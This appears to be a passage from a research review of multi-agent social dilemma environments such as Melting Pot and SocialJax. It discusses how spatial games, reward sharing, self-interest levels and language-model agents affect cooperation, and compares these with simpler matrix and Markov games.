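All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it. The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. This avoids a weakness of Melting Pot's scale, on which the best of several poor agents could score 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organisers called the rational agent. The need for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered a scenario's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed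 from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

Language-model agents may be capable of more than those results show. The model was two generations older than the Gemma 4 in OpenSocialJax, and it sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Several participants also reported much better scores in development than in the final test, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios.

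Moving to text gives researchers less control. On a grid, a patch regrows according to a fixed formula, and researchers can count who ate the last apple. In the contest, a language model helped to simulate the environment, so an agent's success could depend on how that model interpreted its words. Distance, limited sight and physical skill matter only if the text includes them. An agent can promise to clean a river in one sentence, but to clean one in OpenCleanup, it has to find the stations, make the tool and spend time away from the apples.

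Researchers can keep some experimental control by changing only whether players may talk. Xie and colleagues did this in 24 games, which 11 models and 50 people played both with and without messages. Models built for long reasoning scored highly for their private reasoning but often communicated poorly. The best models could match or beat people on outcomes, but people were more consistent in what they thought, said and did. A language model scored the reasoning and the messages, so those scores partly reflect its biases. Guo and colleagues suggest adding communication to OpenSocialJax, which would allow the same comparison on a map whose rules stay fixed.

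## What spatial environments leave out or confound

Agents in the environments covered so far have reciprocated, seized territory, taken turns, settled on conventions, punished, traded and misled one another. For each behaviour, the table lists one environment, the feature that seems to have produced the behaviour, and the simplest non-spatial model that could also produce it.

| Behaviour | Environment | Main ingredient | Simplest model without a map |
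|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Gathering, with agents that remember | Delay: a player can watch its partner for many steps, then respond | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Exclusion | Commons Harvest | Position and irreversibility: one player can guard a doorway, and a stripped patch never recovers | A stock that carries over between rounds, with a contest for the right to lock others out |
| Rotation | Clean Up | Delay: waste builds up gradually after a cleaner leaves | A repeated game in which one volunteer per round is enough |
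| Convention | Allelopathic Harvest | Number of players: nobody can recolour the field alone | Bach or Stravinsky, repeated among many players |
| Punishment | The foraging world with poisonous berries | Delay and position: the harm comes late, and a punisher has to reach its target | A game with fines that succeed more often with practice |
| Trade | Fruit Market | Position: fruit is costly to carry | Linked markets with a transport cost |
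| Deception (weak evidence) | Hidden Agenda | Partial view: few players see an attack | A signalling game with a hidden type |

The evidence for the third column is strongest for position, because researchers moved walls in Commons Harvest and Fruit Market while leaving most other rules alone. It is weaker for partial view. In Fruit Market, for example, researchers changed how far players could see and how far they could trade at the same time.

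Leibo and colleagues chart the concepts that each Melting Pot substrate involves, but describe the chart as only a rough guide. It lists deception as a possible solution in rock-paper-scissors, where the experiments documented scouting but no feints. The chart indicates what behaviour the rules allow, but agents may never learn that behaviour.

### Incentives, exploration or perception

Seven agents in Clean Up might leave the river dirty for several reasons. Each may be better off letting the others clean, which is a problem of incentives. They may never have cleaned for long enough to see an apple grow, which is a problem of exploration. Or they may be unable to tell waste from water. In a matrix game, a rational player who can see the payoff table can fail to cooperate only because of incentives.

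Du and colleagues explain that exploration becomes harder in groups because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player has eight actions, two players have 64 joint actions and seven have about 2.1 million. Useful combinations, such as several players cleaning at once, rarely occur when each agent experiments independently. Agents that see only part of the environment also need more experience to encounter the full variety of situations. But the review also cites an argument that larger populations can help exploration, because each agent's improvement pushes the others to change their established behaviour.

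Several experiments help separate the three explanations. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) rebuilt nine social dilemmas, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. Its agents receive a grid of numbers that identifies each object, so they don't have to learn what waste looks like. Self-interested learners still earned nothing in Clean Up, which makes difficulty recognising objects an unlikely main cause. Sharing some of the rewards raised the return to well over 1,000. But sharing also rewards a player who cleans whenever another player eats, which makes cleaning easier to discover as well as more attractive.

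In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues removed most of the exploration problem. They first trained a single agent in a version of Clean Up with a cap on pollution, so that any cleaning made some apples grow. They then added players one at a time until there were seven, each learning only from its own rewards. In a recording, three of the seven clean at the start of the episode, leave when apples appear, and return only when the apples stop growing.

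An agent gains by cleaning if nobody else will, as in Chicken, so self-interested agents that know how to clean will provide some of the public good. If a group never cleans, that is better evidence of poor exploration than of a strong temptation to free ride.

Another test gives every agent the group's total reward, so that no agent can gain at the group's expense and any remaining shortfall must come from difficulty. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents with a team reward collected fewer apples than one agent did alone. They would all have earned more if six had stood idle while the seventh harvested. In SocialJax's Clean Up, groups that shared everything equally earned 970, compared with 1,780 when each agent's own apples counted twice as much to it as another player's. The likely reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action earned a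 reward. An agent that receives only the group's total can't easily tell whether its own cleaning helped, and it is rewarded even when it does nothing.

Difficulty can also make a game look like a social dilemma when it isn't one. In Externality Mushrooms, a Melting Pot game for five players, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split equally among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. Eating red therefore looks selfish and eating green looks generous. Agents trained in the usual way ate almost only red mushrooms.

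Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same kind grow. Willis and colleagues found that a self-interested player does better by eating green mushrooms, because it gets a share of the points when others eat the new ones. The agents did not learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later. They did learn it when the researchers started with one player, who gets the full 2 points for a green mushroom, and gradually added the others. Sharing rewards did not help, because there was little conflict of interest to resolve.

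A scripted policy, a fixed program written by hand, avoids the problem of learning. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues compared language models in the orchard with a script that eats apples as soon as it can. Every model scored higher than the script, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol were clearly better. Adding a script that harvests with restraint would also test the incentives. If a group of restrained scripts scores well and one greedy script among them scores higher, the environment contains a temptation to defect, regardless of how learning agents behave in it.

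### How much self-interest a game can tolerate

A Schelling diagram shows whether defecting pays. The self-interest level, which Willis and colleagues extended from matrix games to Markov games, measures how much players must care about one another before cooperating pays. The players agree in advance to keep a share s of their own reward and to divide the rest equally among the other players. In a group of n, player i then receives:

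R_i′ = s × R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ_(j≠i) R_j

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which every player prefers to cooperate. In a social dilemma, s* is at least 1/n, the value at which every player receives an equal share of the total.

In the five-player game used earlier to explain Schelling diagrams, a player who switches to cooperation loses 3 points and gives each of the other four 2 points. After the exchange, the player loses 3s by switching and receives (1 − s)/4 × 8, or 2(1 − s), from the others. The player therefore gains by cooperating when 2(1 − s) is greater than 3s, which is when players keep less than 40% of their own rewards (s < 0.4).

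No such calculation is possible on a map, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training:

1. They trained self-interested agents, adding players one at a time.
2. They lowered s in steps and continued training the same agents at each step.
3. They found the value of s with the highest group reward, then chose the largest s whose group reward was not statistically worse.

Starting with self-interested agents makes the test demanding. If even these agents change their behaviour at a given s, a selfish outcome is probably not stable there. The table shows average group rewards over five training runs.

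| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Clean Up. At 0.29, a Commons Harvest player keeps 29% of the value of its apples and gives nearly 12% to each of the other six players.

These figures are good evidence that both games need substantial sharing, but weak evidence that Clean Up needs more. At s = 0.29, the Clean Up result was worse than the best one with a p-value of 0.06, which is below the researchers' cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would fall in the same range.

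Although s* is defined by the game alone, its measured value also depends on the agents and how they are trained. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues ran a similar test without formally estimating self-interest levels. Their Clean Up agents did best at s = 0.25, in line with the earlier estimate. But in the open version of Commons Harvest, their agents earned only two-thirds of the best return at s = 0.25, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents had fully recovered by 0.29. This may be because Willis and colleagues' agents had memory and started with the skills of a lone harvester.

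### Small design choices

Schelling diagrams are just as sensitive to the choice of policies. Willis and colleagues found that a player in Commons Harvest always did better by defecting, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. SocialJax's diagram for the open map shows fear without greed, so a player surrounded by cooperators did better by cooperating. The two teams trained their cooperators with different amounts of sharing, and SocialJax's cooperators tended to hold back even while a defector stripped the trees.

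The SocialJax paper also contains a useful check on labels, because it assigns a classic game to each environment and then measures the incentives.

| Environment | Classic game assigned | Incentives that game should have | Incentives measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Prisoner's Dilemma | Greed and fear | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Prisoner's Dilemma | Greed and fear | Mainly greed |
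| Mushrooms | Chicken | Greed | Fear |
| Coop Mining | Stag Hunt | Fear | Mainly greed |
| Gift Refinement | Stag Hunt | Fear | Fear |

Only Gift Refinement, in which tokens triple when one player gives them to another, fully matches its label. The rules of Coop Mining resemble a Stag Hunt, since players can mine iron alone for 1 point or gold together for 8 points each, but trained cooperators neglected the iron, so a defector could collect more of it. The designers' labels describe the rules, while the diagrams show how particular policies behave under them. A researcher who quotes only the label may therefore misidentify the dilemma the agents face.

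A map's layout changes how much a group needs to share. SocialJax uses the same regrowth rule on all three Commons Harvest maps, with seven players on each.

| Share kept (s) | Open | Closed (one door per room) | Partnership (two doors per room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.40 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.25 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.14 (equal shares) | 420 | 338 | 342 |

With no sharing, groups did equally badly on all three maps. With partial sharing (s = 0.40), groups on the map with single doors earned nearly three times as much as groups on the open map. With equal shares, groups did best on the open map. Guo and colleagues add that one defector can ruin the open orchard, whereas a defector that has emptied one room of the closed map still has to find its way into the other.

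Changing the pollution rate in Clean Up can also change the type of dilemma, even though the rate appears to describe only the river. Under Melting Pot's default settings, waste builds up faster than one agent can remove it, and in SocialJax apples need at least three cleaners. The first agent to clean then gets nothing for its work, so a group in which nobody cleans can remain stuck even if every member would clean if two others did. If one cleaner could keep up with the pollution, the first to clean would benefit at once.

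Researchers have also set very different penalties for being hit by the zapping beam, from removal from the game for a few steps to a fine worth 50 apples. In Gathering, the length of the removal largely determined whether attacking benefited the attacker. Willis and colleagues suggest measuring how the self-interest level changes as resources become scarcer or players gain a way to sanction one another. Repeating that measurement with several beam penalties would show which conclusions about punishment depend on the penalty the designer chose.

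The scale of the rewards can matter, even though multiplying every payoff in a matrix game by ten doesn't change the players' incentives. DeepMind's improved baselines suggested that neural networks may learn better or worse when rewards are rescaled. Scaling up the rewards also weakens the angle-based preferences from McKee and colleagues' experiments, which SocialJax uses too, because the penalty depends only on the ratio between the others' rewards and the agent's own. If every apple were worth 10 points instead of 1, the reward would grow tenfold while the penalty stayed the same, so the penalty's weight would have to grow tenfold to keep the agent equally altruistic.

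### What a training run costs

In the first Melting Pot experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps on a single substrate. Measuring a self-interest level takes a similar amount of training. For each seven-player game, Willis and colleagues trained for 18 million steps at each of 16 stages (seven group sizes and nine levels of sharing). Each run therefore took nearly 290 million steps, and the five runs of one game took about 1.4 billion.

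SocialJax reduces the time by running thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. The table gives steps per second with agents acting at random, on a machine with one Nvidia A100 and 14 processor cores.

| Game | Original version, one copy | SocialJax, one copy | SocialJax, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
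| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |

A single copy of an environment runs slower in SocialJax than in the original, so the speed gain comes entirely from running many copies in parallel. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of Coins, including training, took less than 3 hours in SocialJax, compared with about 150 hours in Melting Pot using one open-source training library and 1,300 hours using another. For Clean Up, they report that SocialJax was 50 to 140 times faster.

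These ratios are approximate. The researchers estimated the Melting Pot times from its speed instead of completing the runs, and an appendix gives a wider range of 30 to 800 times for the suite. Melting Pot agents also learn from images, while SocialJax agents get a simpler grid of numbers. DeepMind has not released the training code behind its published results, so outsiders cannot time it. Still, even a 30-fold speedup makes it practical to repeat experiments that rest on a few runs. If someone rebuilt Gathering to run as fast as Coins, the 40 million steps used in 2017 would take about seven minutes.

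Many matrix games need no training at all. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three numbers: the probability u of cooperating in the first round, the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. If both players use the same p and q, and neither always copies or always reverses the other's last move, their rate of cooperation settles at:

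q / (1 − p + q)

No experiment in a spatial environment explains why forgiveness helps as exactly as a matrix game does. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players who make the wrong move 1% of the time cooperate in only half of all rounds, because each mistake sets off a chain of retaliation. If they forgive 30% of defections, they cooperate in 97% of rounds.

### Small games with changing states

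Small Markov games with no spatial layout fall between matrix games and spatial environments. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) describes their usual form, in which each state has its own payoff table.

Suppose two herders share a pasture. While the pasture is healthy, a herder who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2. If either defects, the pasture degrades permanently and yields nothing afterwards. If both always cooperate, each earns 1 per round, worth 1/(1 − γ) at discount factor γ. A herder who defects while the other cooperates gets 2 now and nothing later, so cooperation is stable when γ is at least 1/2.

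Each herder can decide what to do by looking at the pasture, so the herders don't need to remember each other's moves as players in the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma do. Two states are therefore enough to represent irreversible depletion and show how it can deter defection, without patches, doors or beams.

Damage to a shared resource deters overuse only if the players' own actions cause it. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) shows that, under two common rules for how successful strategies spread, changes of game can't promote cooperation if they happen regardless of what the players do. For example, a drought that ruins a pasture however much it is grazed gives herders no reason to graze less. Some changing games also reduce to a fixed one. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses a single "effective" payoff table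 to analyse games that switch between several tables.

Other models let players and environment keep changing each other. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) traces this approach to work by Joshua Weitz and colleagues, in which the proportions of cooperators and defectors rise and fall with the quality of the environment. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020) found persistent oscillations among learning players whose resource could be prosperous or degraded. The self-interested agents in Clean Up went through a similar cycle of cleaning, leaving and coming back when the apples ran out, but within an episode, after they had learned.

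Theorists can sometimes calculate what agents will learn instead of simulating it. In a contribution to *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), Wolfram Barfuss explains that one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning can behave like the replicator equation, in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. He reports that greater concern for the future can by itself turn a tragedy of the commons into a game in which agents mostly learn to cooperate. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also takes up this theme. Uncertainty about the state of the environment can also make agents more likely to cooperate.

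In Gathering, more patient agents were more aggressive. The two findings are compatible, because a herder who defects ruins its own future rewards, while a player who removes a rival can collect apples alone for a while. A small game could also represent Gathering, using one state with the rival present and one with it absent. But its designer would have to know that this distinction mattered and specify the probability that an attack succeeds, which in the spatial game depends on how well the agents learn to aim.

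Adding states to a matrix game until it captures everything on a spatial map quickly becomes impractical. Seven players can occupy a map of 300 squares in about 2 × 10^17 ways, even ignoring apples and waste. Small games are therefore most useful for testing explanations of behaviour seen on a map. If a two-state game reproduces the behaviour, the map's other features were probably not essential to it.

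### Missing people, rules and institutions

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the first Melting Pot left out communication, turn-based games and games involving physics. They call communication the largest missing area of research and see no reason why later scenarios could not include it. It is also the most serious omission, because talking helped human groups in the commons far more than fines did. The language-model contest of 2024 added conversation but dropped the grid, so it did not show how conversation would change behaviour in a spatial environment. Leaving out turn-taking matters less, since ordinary game theory handles sequential moves well. A grid can't easily represent momentum or the strength needed to push someone aside, although Beattie and colleagues argued that flat grids lose little expressiveness.

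Spatial environments also lack lasting institutions. Agents keep their habits from one episode to the next, but the map resets, and no council, treasury or written rule survives. Willis and colleagues describe reward exchange, in which players swap a fixed share of their rewards, as a contract, but the experimenters choose the terms and no player can refuse or break them. The researchers defend a single fixed share as much simpler than payments that depend on every action in every state, and suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits in this way. The nations would first have to agree on the share and find a way to enforce it, which is itself a social dilemma.

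In the standard Melting Pot format, the same players stay for the whole episode, except those removed by a beam. The test with unfamiliar partners partly makes up for this by placing newcomers in established groups. But all the players start together, so a group never has to absorb someone who arrives halfway through or replace a cleaner who leaves for good.

Populations are also small. The first Melting Pot games had between two and sixteen players, and most had about eight. Group size can change the outcome even within that range. Willis and colleagues found that two to four self-interested agents kept the Commons Harvest orchard alive, while groups of five to seven destroyed it. Their explanation is that each harvester in a larger group bears a smaller share of the later loss.

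To address the concern about the number of agents, SocialJax tested seven of its games with 20 agents and reported only a modest slowdown. The figures are hard to interpret because Clean Up ran about twice as fast with 20 agents as with the usual seven, which suggests that other settings differed. The agents also acted at random, so the test shows that the simulator can run with more agents, but not that they can learn to cooperate. Studies without a map have used much larger groups, with up to 256 players running strategies written by language models.

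Melting Pot's tests change the players but keep the physical rules that agents trained under. OpenSocialJax addresses this limitation with hidden rules, but all of its worlds are variations on a river and an orchard.

Few of these environments have been checked against human behaviour. Leibo and colleagues want agents to cope with strangers "who may well be human", but the strangers in their tests are bots. They suggest that an agent's effect on the bots' rewards may indicate how it would affect people, which is plausible only if the bots respond as people would. Leibo and colleagues claimed to model only habit in Gathering and Wolfpack. This is a fair defence, but testing it requires data on what people do by habit in those games.

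McKee and colleagues compared people with agents in Clean Up, but they did not test whether a simpler model would have predicted the people's behaviour equally well. To compare spatial and matrix games directly, researchers could have people play both a spatial game and a matrix game built from its measured payoffs. They would then fit a model to the behaviour in each game and test which model better predicted what new groups did when the rules of the spatial game changed.
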